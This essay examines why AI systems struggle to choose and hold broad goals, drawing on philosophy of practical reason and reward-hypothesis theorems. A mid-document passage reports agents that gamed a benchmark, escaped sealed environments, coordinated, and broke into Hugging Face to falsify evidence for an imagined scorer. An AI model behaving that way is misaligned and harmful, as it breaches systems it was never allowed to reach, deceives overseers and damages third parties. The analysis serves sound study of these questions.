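# Why AI systems struggle with big-picture goals: carrying out a given objective versus choosing what to pursue

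## Carrying out a goal and choosing one

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become very good at reaching goals that others set for them. Many researchers think these systems are much worse at keeping a broad aim in view through long work and at judging which goals are worth pursuing. People can rarely say in full what they want, which makes it hard to tell how much of the problem comes from the AI systems themselves.

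AI can solve very hard problems once someone has stated them exactly. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), it was the latest of hundreds of long-standing open problems that AI has helped to solve since September. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that public models are quickly getting better at the skills needed for AI research and development, and that those skills are getting harder to measure. It is much less clear how well AI does when a problem is stated loosely.

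### A library and some vocabulary

Suppose a town council's only instruction to an AI system is to make the library serve the town well. The system can see the catalogue, the budget and the room bookings, and it can write to the staff.

An AI system asked to improve a library could try to increase the number of loans, for example by buying more copies of popular novels or opening late on Thursdays. The number of loans is then its *objective*, the target that designers build a system to hit or that a user tells it to hit, often written as a number to make as large as possible. *Optimisation* is the search for the action or design that scores best on an objective. Loans are also a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what someone actually cares about. A loan shows that a book left the building, but not that anyone read it, and the count misses people who come in only to read the newspapers and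 keep warm.

Now suppose the money runs short and the system has to decide what kind of library this should be. It could be an archive that keeps the town's records, a study space for pupils who share a bedroom at home, or a meeting place. The loan count can't settle this, because an excellent archive may lend almost nothing. Each kind of library could have its own measure (records preserved, desks in use, people through the door), and once the council picks one, the system can start optimising again. Picking the measure is a different activity from optimising. It is an example of *choosing ends*, which means deciding which final goals to have, or what a vague goal should amount to in practice.

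A *final goal* is something a person wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something they want only as a means to it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) recounts an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI agent asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis (which was proved this year) converts the solar system into computing hardware so that it has enough power for the job. The proof is the agent's final goal, and the hardware is an instrumental one.

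Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines an *agent* as an entity that perceives and acts, which is broad enough to cover thermostats and nations. In current use, the word has the narrower meaning of an AI system, usually a language model with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, that takes many steps towards a goal. A *long-horizon task* is one that needs many dependent steps, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Researchers commonly measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it, as Kwa and colleagues (2025) did in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

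A long task can have a precise goal. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how members of the community ran two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and several separate proof checkers to confirm that the proof held. They finished about a day after he released it. Such a task is *well-specified*: anyone can check its success against criteria fixed in advance. The library job might take an agent only an afternoon, but it has no agreed definition of "serves the town well" to check the result against.

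### How a language model comes by its goal

A language model is a very large neural network, a program with an enormous number of adjustable numerical settings. Its developers train it in two broad stages. First, they have it predict the next word in huge amounts of text, adjusting the settings after each guess to make the right word slightly more likely. This gives the model broad, second-hand knowledge of the subjects people write about, including town libraries. Then, in a stage called *reinforcement learning*, they set it tasks, score its answers, and adjust the settings to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from people who compare answers, or from a program that runs the model's code to see whether it works.

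Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answer. Developers find it harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. A developer who wanted to reward good judgment about libraries would wait years for a score, and the town would probably dispute it.

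The model receives its user's goal only after all this, and in words. An older system such as a chess program has winning written into its code, whereas an agent that reads the council's instruction has to interpret a sentence. The agent's training objectives, predicting the next word and earning reward, shaped how it interprets sentences, but neither was specifically about libraries.

In *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (Quanta Magazine, 2022), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls an old machine with a command called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". When she typed something that produced an error, DWIM guessed what she had meant, and it was right surprisingly often. A language model makes the same kind of guess over a much wider range. But guessing what a town wants from its library may be a different kind of problem from guessing which command someone meant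 to type.

### Where the worry comes from

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised this issue in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He described draughts programs that chose moves by adding up weighted factors, such as the value of the pieces and how freely they could move. The better programs also reviewed past games and changed the weights to fit the games they had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat the person who had written it. The program could revise its proxies for a good position, but it had no occasion to revise the goal of winning, which came with the rules.

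Wiener worried about what would happen when people applied the technique outside games. A bottle factory owner who programs his factory for maximum productivity may go bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A learning machine for nuclear war would have to practise on war games, because there aren't enough real wars to learn from. If the scoring rules of the game departed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of the country's survival. People who repeat Wiener's warning tend to leave out its condition. He wrote that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to step in, its users had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". A slow machine with someone ready to switch it off leaves more room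 for error, and an agent that works unattended for a day falls somewhere in between.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Norbert Wiener contrasted American "know-how" with "know-what", the capacity to determine what one's purposes are to be. His example was an engineer who bought an expensive player-piano and turned out to be fascinated by the mechanism but to have no interest in the music. The blog post *QOTD: a lack of "know-what"* (2011) reproduces the passage.

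Russell took up the argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine pursues it. Reinforcement learning and route-finding both fit this description. The model works well in an artificial setting such as Go, because the rules define the whole objective. Outside such settings, he argues, people almost never manage to write the objective down completely and correctly, and a more capable machine will pursue the faulty version more effectively. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article based on the book, he gives social-media algorithms as a current example. They were given the objective of raising click-through, the rate at which users click on what they see, and by his account they learned to do so by changing what users prefer.

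The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would surely understand the problems it was causing. Russell replied that a machine may know that people object and still give their objections no weight, because its objective leaves them out. Mitchell thinks human intelligence is closely tied to goals, a sense of self and a social setting. She suspects that a generally intelligent machine would have to develop its goals in a similar way, and that nobody could simply insert them.

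Language models don't fit neatly into either Brooks's or Russell's account. Their training follows Russell's standard model closely, because it adjusts them to raise a fixed score. In use, however, they respond to a written request, and they have absorbed a great deal of knowledge about what people usually mean by such requests. The dispute between Brooks and Russell is therefore partly a factual one about whether that knowledge steers what the system does.

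### Three claims in one

People who say that AI struggles with big-picture goals may mean any of three things, and they often cite evidence for one to support another.

The drift claim is that agents lose track of a broad goal over long work. The council's agent might begin by asking how to serve the town and, two weeks later, be trying to raise the open rate of the library newsletter. Researchers call this gradual departure *goal drift*. The judgment claim is that agents are poor at assessing what matters overall. In this case, the agent remembers its instruction but wrongly concludes that the town's greatest need from its library is a new logo. The specification claim is that people can't state a complete goal, so they can't give one to an agent. For example, the councillors might not realize how much they value the reading room until the agent proposes closing it.

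A falling success rate on longer tasks doesn't establish the drift claim, because success falls with length even for an agent whose aim never changes. Suppose an agent runs the same small risk of a fatal error in every hour of work. Its chance of success after *t* hours is then 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. An agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks would complete a quarter of sixteen-hour tasks and an eighth of twenty-four-hour ones without any drift. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) takes its title from this pattern. Better evidence would come from experiments that observe the goal directly, for instance by distracting the agent and recording which aim its later actions serve. Another test is to repeat the original instruction halfway through. If that restores the work, the agent had probably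 lost the goal, and if it changes nothing, the agent was probably making ordinary mistakes. Long runs that still fit their original instruction without anyone correcting them would count against the claim.

The judgment claim is harder to test because there is no answer key. The usual method is to have an AI and experienced people make the same open-ended choice, then have other experts rate the results without knowing which is which. Results that consistently favour the people would support the claim, especially if the AI then carries out its poor choice with great skill. Parity would count against it. But experts disagree with one another, and some choices take years to prove good or bad. Ordinary benchmarks are little help because, as the writer Ramez Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), automatically marked tests favour clear-cut tasks over messy real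 work. Companies' reports on their own agents cover more realistic work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, reports that agents now finish nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, while people stay central to the work. However, the company chooses what to measure, and finishing a task is little evidence that it was worth setting.

Another problem with this kind of evidence is its age. Wiener expected that the brain would beat the machine at some level of policy for a long time, and that this level would keep rising. If he was right, poor results from the models of 2024 may be very weak evidence about those of late 2026.

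Two kinds of evidence bear on the claim that people cannot fully specify their goals. Studies can show how often people carefully write down what they want and then reject something that satisfies it. Theorems can show whether certain kinds of aim can be expressed as a single number, although a theorem is only as relevant as its assumptions. The claim has to exclude games and formal proofs, where people do state the goal completely. A subtler objection is that a complete statement may be unnecessary. Town councils never give human librarians a full account of what the town wants, but libraries still work because librarians ask, look around and use their judgment. Russell accepts that people "cannot necessarily articulate" their values and needs, and he proposes building machines that start out unsure of the objective and learn it from how people behave.

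The importance of each claim depends on the others. If people could state their goals completely, poor judgment in an agent would matter much less, because the instructions would already settle the choices that need judgment. An incomplete instruction would do little harm if agents had excellent judgment, because they would fill the gaps roughly as the council would have. Drift can do damage in either case, since an agent can stray from even a perfect brief. But an agent that never drifts may be following the wrong reading of a vague brief, which in a long project could harm the town more than drift would.

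## Philosophical arguments over whether goals can be chosen by optimising

Once the council has decided that its library should be a study space, an AI system can search for the arrangement that keeps the most desks in use. Could it have reached the decision itself by the same kind of search? A short argument suggests that it could not:

1. To optimise is to search for the option that scores best on some criterion, so an optimiser needs a criterion before it can start.
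2. A final goal is a criterion for judging whatever someone does for its sake, so choosing a final goal means choosing a criterion.
3. To choose between final goals by optimising, the chooser would have to score them on some higher criterion.
4. If the chooser found that higher criterion by optimising too, it must have used a higher one still.
5. Nobody can complete an endless series of such choices, so the series stops at a criterion that the chooser did not find by optimising.

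The top goal of any optimiser must therefore come from somewhere else, such as its designer, its history or a way of choosing that isn't optimisation. This doesn't rule out a machine that chooses its goals, because computer programs can do things other than optimise. The argument applies to the councillors as much as to the agent.

Few people would dispute that optimising needs a criterion, though the criterion may be implicit. Biologists can say what natural selection favours, for example, even though nobody wrote down a criterion for it. Settling for a plan that is good enough also requires a standard for what counts as good enough. Even with a criterion, some choices may not have an answer. In what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices, neither option is better than the other, yet they aren't equal.

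The claim that choosing a final goal means choosing a criterion is more open to attack. A school-leaver who wants a vocation might compare medicine and carpentry by how absorbing she would find each, pick medicine, and come to care about her patients for their own sake. The philosopher David Schmidtz has defended cases of this kind as genuine choices of final ends. They don't stop the regress, since she already wanted a vocation, but they show that a choice can be genuine even when a higher criterion guides it. The library example raises a different doubt. The council already has an end, serving the town, but that end is vague. Choosing what kind of library to run may be a way of making it more specific, in which case nobody has to pick a new criterion from a list.

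The final step assumes that each goal depends on a higher one. Goals might instead support and correct one another, like the answers in a crossword, with no highest goal.

### Reason and desire

David Hume wrote in the 1730s that reason is the slave of the passions. Reason can tell the councillors that longer hours will bring in more pupils, but they must already want to help pupils. Garver's review of Henry Richardson's *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends* lists the maxims that grew out of this view, including that we deliberate only about means, never about ends. For a Humean, the regress of goals ends harmlessly in desires that nobody chose, and what people call choosing a goal is weighing wants they already have.

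Bernard Williams developed a much richer version in his essay *Internal and external reasons*. He started from a crude model in which a person has a reason to do something exactly when it would serve one of their desires. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. He thinks he has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, but it would be odd to agree with him. Williams therefore excluded desires and plans that depend on false beliefs. He also allowed that people can have reasons they haven't noticed, for example because they don't know a relevant fact.

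Williams then broadened both the motivations that deliberation starts from and what it can do with them. What he called a person's "motivational set" contains loyalties, emotional reactions, habits of evaluation and long-term projects as well as desires. Someone deliberating can fit two aims together by doing one after the other. They can decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to them, and Williams pointed out that this doesn't imply that both aims supply different amounts of a single commodity. They can also look for what he called constitutive solutions, as when a person who wants an entertaining evening decides what would make it entertaining. Vividly imagining an outcome can remove the desire for it or create a new desire.

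If Williams is right, a Humean can accept nearly everything that people ordinarily mean by choosing ends. Weighing two aims without a common measure isn't optimising in the sense of the argument above, because there is no score to maximise.

Williams did not accept that a person can have a reason to do something regardless of what they want. His example was Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story whose male ancestors were all soldiers and who hates everything about military life. Owen's family insist that there is a reason for him to join the army. Williams argued that for this to be true in the sense they intend, Owen would have to be able to come to want to enlist by deliberating correctly. But Owen has no motive from which that deliberation could start, and if he had one, the family would only be pointing out a reason that depends on what he already wants. Williams concluded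 that claims like the family's are very probably all false.

Starting motives therefore matter a great deal on Williams's account. An agent that cared only about the loan count could not reason its way to the idea that the town needs an archive, however clever it was. A language model starts with far more material, because people have written at length about what they want from libraries. Williams was writing about people, so he didn't have to ask whether knowing about a motive can substitute for having it.

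### Making a vague end specific

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about what is "toward the end", and many readers have taken him to mean that we deliberate only about means. Aurel Kolnai disagreed in a 1962 paper, *Deliberation Is of Ends*. Bernard Williams credits him with the point that merely discovering that an action would cause some end isn't yet practical reasoning. A council that learns a bigger sign would bring in more visitors starts to deliberate only when it asks whether those visitors are worth the cost of the sign, because it is then comparing ends.

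David Wiggins's *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975, reprinted 1980) distinguishes two ways in which something can be, in Aristotle's phrase, "toward" an end. It can be a means to an end that is already settled and specific, as a cloak is a way of keeping warm and a drug is a way of relieving pain. The only question then is what will bring the end about. It can also be part of the end, as a good conversation may be part of a good evening. Someone who wants to live well has to find out what living well would consist of, and Wiggins reads Aristotle as treating this as partly an intellectual problem, which practical wisdom deals with. He also reads Aristotle as holding that we wish for something because we think it good, whereas Hume's followers hold that we think it good because we wish for it. The two camps therefore disagree less about whether people deliberate over ends than about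 whether the result can be correct in any sense beyond fitting what the person already wanted.

Decision theory and welfare economics explain how to choose efficient means but don't explain which ends to aim at. Richardson's 1994 book set out to fill that gap. His key idea is *specification*, a relation between two ends. Roughly, one end specifies another if anything that satisfied the narrower end would also count as satisfying the broader one, and the narrower end adds relevant detail about who, when, where or how. In the chapter *Specifying ends*, he presents this as an alternative both to deducing an answer from a rule and to looking for means. Deduction would need ends that hold without exception for every possible act, and he thinks our ends needn't be like that. The added detail could be arbitrary, but in his earlier dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson pointed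 out that a person's other ends bear on how best to specify any one of them, though these ends may conflict.

The council wants to run a library that serves the town well, keep the town's records safe, and give every child a fair chance at school. It can afford to heat one large room.

A councillor proposes that the library serve the town well *by giving people without a quiet place at home somewhere to study after school and in the evenings*. This specifies the goal, because anything that achieved it would be a way of serving the town, and the added words say for whom and when. "By hosting the mayor's receptions" doesn't specify the goal, because the receptions could go well without doing the town any good. The number of loans may be a useful proxy, but "by raising the number of loans" isn't a specification either, because loans can rise while the library gets worse.

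Next the council checks the proposal against its other ends. It fits well with giving children a fair chance but conflicts with keeping the records safe, because the heated room is also the only dry one. The records could go to the county archive, and a councillor suggests that "safe" was all the town ever meant. An elderly resident then says that she looks up her family in those registers and can't travel thirty miles to do it. So the council specifies that end too: the records should be safe *and open to anyone in the town who asks*. It sends the originals to the archive and puts scans on the library computers. The people who come in to read the newspapers and keep warm can stay, because they mostly come in the morning. The council needs a number only at this point, perhaps desks in use after four o'clock, which an AI system can then optimise.

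No one scored the study space against the archive on a common scale. A critic could reply that there was a scale all along, because the council was maximising how well its ends fitted together. But optimising coherence would require a measure of how coherent each set of ends is, and the ends were changing as the council went along. The resident's remark, for example, changed what the council meant by keeping the records.

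I think the critic still has a better objection. Another council could begin with the same vague phrase and slightly different attachments, and end up with an excellent archive and nowhere to study. Both results might be coherent, in which case a resident who hates one of them can't show that her council reasoned badly. Specification also has to begin from an end that somebody already holds. Richardson accepts a generalised form of the view that reasons depend on a person's motives, so he is closer to Williams than the slogans suggest. The regress argument still holds as a claim about optimising alone, but it doesn't show that people adopt their ends blindly.

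### Goals that take shape during the work

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, made a related argument about computing in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). He argued that a well-structured problem needs, among other things, a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way of applying that test. When an architect designs a house, the client's first description gives no such test. As the architect works, each decision calls up further requirements from memory. Deciding on a heating system brings up questions about fuel, and the client sees a sketch and realises that she wants the kitchen to face the garden. Each small part of the problem is well structured by the time the architect works on it, although the design as a whole never was.

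In Simon's account, the criteria come from memory and from the client, so a designer can add them halfway through the job without any regress. He saw no need for a new kind of mental process to explain this, since a program with a large memory and some way of recognising when to consult it could do the same. He also warned that a designer who solves the pieces one at a time can lose track of how they affect one another. There is a similar worry about long AI projects today.

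Simon showed how a problem-solver can pick up criteria, but not that the criteria will be good. The architect in his example might draw on memory and propose a double garage for a client who doesn't drive, and it would be up to the client to reject it.

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith was much more doubtful about machines. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he separated *reckoning*, the calculation at which computers excel, from *judgment*, dispassionate deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and answerable to the actual situation. He argued that judgment requires a system to understand that its representations are about a world that may differ from them, and to care when they are wrong. He was building on the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn.

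Part of Smith's case described the technology of the time. The neural networks he had in mind were good at finding patterns in huge numbers of weak clues, as in recognising a face, but poor at the long chains of inference that older, rule-based programs could handle. That contrast no longer holds, now that Alpöge and the language model Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis and members of the Lean community have confirmed the proof with several separate checkers. In 2019 it was also natural to think of a neural network as giving an answer and stopping. A coding agent now runs the code it has written, reads the error and tries again, so in a limited way it does check its picture of the world against the world and correct it.

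Smith's demand that a system must care about getting things right doesn't depend on the state of the technology in the same way, and no test score could settle it. An incident this year may illustrate what he meant. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents, in sealed environments for training and testing, found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet. About 30 to 40 per cent of their test tasks were impossible as instructed, and the agents solved them by working out the function that generated the benchmark's answers. They then wrongly assumed that there was a scorer that would read their transcripts and mark them down for cheating. About 1,200 of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where AI developers share their work, to find out how the supposed scorer worked and to falsify the evidence.

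The agents did a great deal of skilled reckoning about something imaginary, and Smith could fairly take this as an illustration of his view. But people also go to absurd lengths to satisfy inspectors who never come. A minority of the agents refused to take part, calling the plan unethical and outside the scope of their task. Smith could answer that using the word "unethical" isn't the same as being committed to anything. But if no behaviour could count as commitment, his criterion would be of little use for telling which systems have judgment.

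### Goals that come from outside

*Critique of Agent Model* (Xing, Deng and Hou, 2026) compares AI agents on their goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. It calls a system *agentic* if its competence lies in workflows that engineers have built around the model, such as prompts and tools that steer it from one step to the next. An *agentive* system would have these structures inside it, and its abilities would arise from its own organisation. On this view, today's agents are agentic, including those that do impressive work on software, and their goals come from outside them.

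Xing and colleagues propose a design for the other kind. It would break its own goals into a hierarchy, simulate the results of its actions with a separately trained model of the world, and let its identity develop with experience. In a passage Downes (2026) quotes, they say the agent would also keep learning after release, by adjusting its own parameters from real experience and by training on imagined sequences of events. Xing and colleagues intend the system to remain under human oversight.

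One reply is that human goals come from outside too, so if an outside origin disqualified a goal, nobody would have any goals of their own. *Autoreflection* (2026) draws on a tradition in developmental psychology, going back to Lev Vygotsky, in which children acquire a sense of "I" from other people. Adults name them, speak to them and hold them responsible as selves before they have much of a self. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) build a similar idea into their definition of an agent as a system whose actions and goals always depend on its accessible history, its adaptive repertoire and its environment.

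So the difference can't lie only in where a goal comes from. What the holder can do with the goal may matter more. A woman whose parents taught her to be generous can decide at thirty that they were naive about generosity, and argue this from other things they taught her. *Math for AI safety* (2026) takes a roughly similar view, treating agency as a matter of degree: a thermostat pursues a temperature, a chess engine plans many moves ahead towards checkmate, and a human being chooses goals, revises them and may pursue them for decades.

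An AI agent's goal can also be easier for others to replace than a person's. *Autoreflection* describes OpenClaw, a community-built agent system that keeps components such as identity and memory in editable text files and can run on any language model. Someone with access to the files could give the agent a new history overnight, which nobody can do to an adult human. This applies less to the dispositions that training has built into a model's numerical settings, which are already internal in a fairly plain sense and much harder to edit.

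The Social Europe article and *Math for AI safety* draw opposite conclusions from the Hugging Face incident. The Social Europe article defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and argues that the agents lacked it because they broke out to serve an assigned goal more perfectly. *Math for AI safety* uses the incident to argue against what it calls an "old reflex", the idea that a goal can belong only to the human operator. The agents took up the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, and no human had supplied it.

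These readings are compatible if one distinguishes final goals from instrumental ones. The developers gave the agents the final goal of succeeding at the tasks, and the agents came up with hacking the site as a means to it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) describes this division of labour as the ordinary purpose of AI agents. People hand over an end goal because they can't specify every plan and sub-goal in advance.

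The agents that refused are a problem for the Social Europe article, whose author had earlier proposed testing for agency by whether a system can refuse a task on the basis of its own values or interests. One could reply that their values came from training and so weren't really their own, but that brings back the problem about upbringing. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) goes much further in the other direction, describing agentic AI as already able to represent, evaluate and revise its own goals. The article is theoretical, and the incident doesn't support its claim. Apart from the minority that refused, the agents revised their methods ingeniously but did not change the goal.

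### Does a capable agent need one fixed goal?

The regress argument ends with a top criterion that the agent didn't choose by optimising. Many writers on AI risk have pictured advanced AI in just this way, with a single final goal in permanent charge of everything else. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asked why anyone should expect that. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do most of what people can do.)

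The post describes the assumed structure as a wrapper around powerful abilities, each directed at a sub-goal such as winning a chess game or devising a proof. The wrapper is an outermost loop that aims at the final goal and decides which ability to use. It doesn't make the system good at anything, since the goal of making paperclips includes no information about how to play chess. The wrapper controls the abilities but isn't affected by them, so nothing the system learns inside it can change the final goal.

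Humans don't have this structure, nostalgebraist objected. Their goals change, often with their approval, whereas a wrapper would try to prevent such changes. Yet humans became vastly more capable than other apes without it. People can see that a chess move may win a game, which may win a prize, which may pay for the groceries, but this doesn't mean that a single chain of goals governs a whole life. An agent with a fixed final goal would want to protect it, which explains why a wrapper would last but not how one would come about. This matters because an agent without a wrapper might be morally uncertain and open to persuasion, as people are.

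Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about advanced AI, argued in 2023 that the ability to carry out long projects goes together with wanting things. He used "wanting" in a purely behavioural sense, to mean that a system keeps returning to some target whatever gets in its way. He reasoned that long projects in the real world meet too many unforeseen obstacles for any plan to cover, so a system that completes them must be good at getting round obstacles and returning to its target. He added that this target needn't be the one its developers trained it on.

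*How could a machine end up with its own priorities*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, restates the argument with medical examples. Simple drug discovery might be enough to cure Alzheimer's disease, but curing ageing seems to call for a persistent system that would decide for itself what it needed to learn and then run the experiments.

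Soares and nostalgebraist may not disagree much. Soares's argument requires an agent to keep a target for as long as a project lasts, while nostalgebraist denies that it must hold one target forever, above all others. Both can be true of people, who finish cathedrals and doctorates but also change their minds about religion. The evolutionary story on the book's website seems to support nostalgebraist slightly, because evolution gave humans separate desires for hot meals, friends and better axes, rather than a single overriding drive to have descendants from which they worked out that eating was useful.

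Defenders of the fixed-goal picture also argue that an agent whose goals keep shifting resembles a group of agents competing for the same resources. On this view, its present version has reason to stop later versions from undoing its work, and a sufficiently capable agent could eventually modify itself to end the conflict, perhaps by locking in a compromise between its goals. This argument has some force for an agent whose goals really do conflict, but much less for one that regards some changes of goal as improvements. The council that revised its view of the records, for example, had no wish to protect its earlier view. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post made the related objection that the same reasoning would predict that humans are automatically strategic, which they are not.

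Critics of Soares have raised another objection, about language models. A model instructed to achieve one thing will look for ways around obstacles, and it will do the same for the opposite goal if the instruction changes. The system persists towards a target, but the instruction sets that target. A defender of Soares can accept this and reply that the system still wants something in the behavioural sense, and that whether people can reliably control what it wants is a separate issue. That reply is fair but concedes a lot, because the alarming conclusion requires a want that stays the same when the instruction changes.

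The Hugging Face agents offer evidence for both sides. They kept going at impossible tasks and treated their containment as one more obstacle, much as Soares predicted, but they were also serving tasks that developers had set them. According to the Social Europe article, OpenAI had wiped the agents' communication channels between training and testing, but training had reinforced the hacking and the coordination, and the agents rebuilt both from scratch. Something therefore outlasted the particular task, though it was a way of working and not obviously a goal.

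Argument alone won't show whether training tends to produce agents with a fixed interpretation of their goals, and researchers have begun to measure how consistently models pursue any goal. In the library example, an agent with a fixed reading of "serve the town well" would carry on with it even after the elderly resident had explained what was wrong. An agent without one could learn from her, but a persuasive supplier of self-service kiosks could also change its mind.

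## What theorems show about goals written as a single number

In the library example, the council chose its number, desks in use after four o'clock, only after deliberating. In reinforcement learning, the developer starts with a *reward*, a number that the agent receives after each step, and the agent learns to behave in ways that bring in more of it. Whatever the developer wants has to be expressed through these rewards, and which goals can be expressed this way is a mathematical question.

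Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, wrote in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...". Researchers call this claim the *reward hypothesis*. A scalar is a single number, the cumulative sum is the running total of those numbers, and the expected value is the average of that total over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

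John McCarthy, another founder of AI, described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) points out that if he and Sutton were both right, anyone who fully solved reinforcement learning would have built AI. The paper aims to find the exact conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

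Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that alternates between observing and acting. A *history* is the full record of its observations and actions over some period, such as "long queue at the front desk, open a second desk, short queue, close the second desk." They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories. Because an agent can rarely be sure what its actions will lead to, the preferences also have to cover gambles, such as a 70 per cent chance of one history and a 30 per cent chance of another. An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. In a given environment, each policy amounts to a gamble over histories, so preferences between gambles are also preferences between policies. For work that never ends, one policy counts as better than another if it is ahead from some point onward.

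Another way to rank policies is by reward. Each step earns a reward, and a *discount* between 0 and 1 multiplies all the reward that comes after it. With a discount of 0.9, rewards of 2, 3 and 5 add up to 2 + 0.9 × (3 + 0.9 × 5), or 8.75. The reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the latest step. In these terms, the reward hypothesis is that every goal has a reward and a discount that rank policies in the same order as the goal does.

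### Five conditions on a goal

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had solved a simpler version of the problem that involved a single choice between gambles. They set out four conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences.

*Completeness* requires a decision-maker, for every pair of gambles, to prefer one or be indifferent between them. A council can be equally happy to open late on Tuesdays or Thursdays and still satisfy the axiom, but it violates the axiom if it has no view about some pair.

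*Transitivity* rules out circular preferences. If the council prefers a study space to an archive and an archive to a meeting place, it must prefer the study space to the meeting place.

Under *independence*, a preference between two gambles doesn't depend on the outcomes they share. Suppose the council would rather have a new boiler than new windows, and must choose between two lottery tickets. One gives a boiler on heads, the other gives windows on heads, and both give carpets on tails. The council must prefer the boiler ticket, even if the coin nearly always lands tails. Many people break this rule in the Allais paradox, where their choice between two gambles flips when the same chance of the same prize is removed from both.

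*Continuity* requires a break-even point. If the council prefers a new building to a mended roof, and a mended roof to a fire that destroys the collection, there must be some probability at which it would be indifferent between the mended roof for certain and a gamble between the new building and the fire. A council that refused to accept any added risk of fire, for any gain, would break the axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 result by Melvin Hausner to show that an agent with this attitude to safety needs a list of numbers in order of priority, in which reward matters only between equally safe options. Taken literally, this agent would give up any amount of reward for the smallest gain in safety, so it would keep a library closed if opening it added any risk of fire.

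Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a *utility*, a number for each outcome, such that the preferred gamble is always the one with the higher average utility. The scale is arbitrary, as it is with Celsius and Fahrenheit. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) therefore treat reward and utility as a kind of notation. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different sets of numbers mean the same thing if they represent the same preferences.

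The four axioms are almost enough to establish Sutton's hypothesis. If every history has a utility, the agent can be rewarded after each step by the amount that step changed the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the right total. But calculating them requires a record of everything that has happened, because the reward for shelving a book today might depend on something the agent did last March.

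Bowling and colleagues found the extra condition that makes it possible to pay for each step without such a memory. They call it *temporal γ-indifference*, where γ (gamma) is the discount. Take two possible futures, *A* and *B*, and put the same step *t* in front of each. The step must multiply the gap between them by a factor γ(*t*), which is the same for every pair of futures:

*u*(*t* then *A*) − *u*(*t* then *B*) = γ(*t*) × [*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)]

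The axiom is stated as indifference between two gambles, without reference to utilities. If γ is 1, for instance, a council facing a coin toss between a good year and a bad year must be indifferent to which year would begin with an hour of stocktaking. In general, adding the same opening step to two futures can shrink the difference in their value, or remove it if γ is zero, but it can't enlarge the difference or reverse their order.

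Their Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward *r* and discount γ reproduce them, with the utility of a history built up one step at a time:

*u*(*t* then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*)

An efficient procedure can construct the reward from the preferences. The theorem also covers a designer who has a separate agent pursue a goal, in which case the histories consist of what the designer observes.

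So the reward hypothesis holds for a goal if and only if the goal satisfies the five axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude that expressing a goal as a Markov reward forces it to obey all five axioms, even if it did not before. They advise researchers to stay open to other ways of expressing goals.

### A goal that needs a memory

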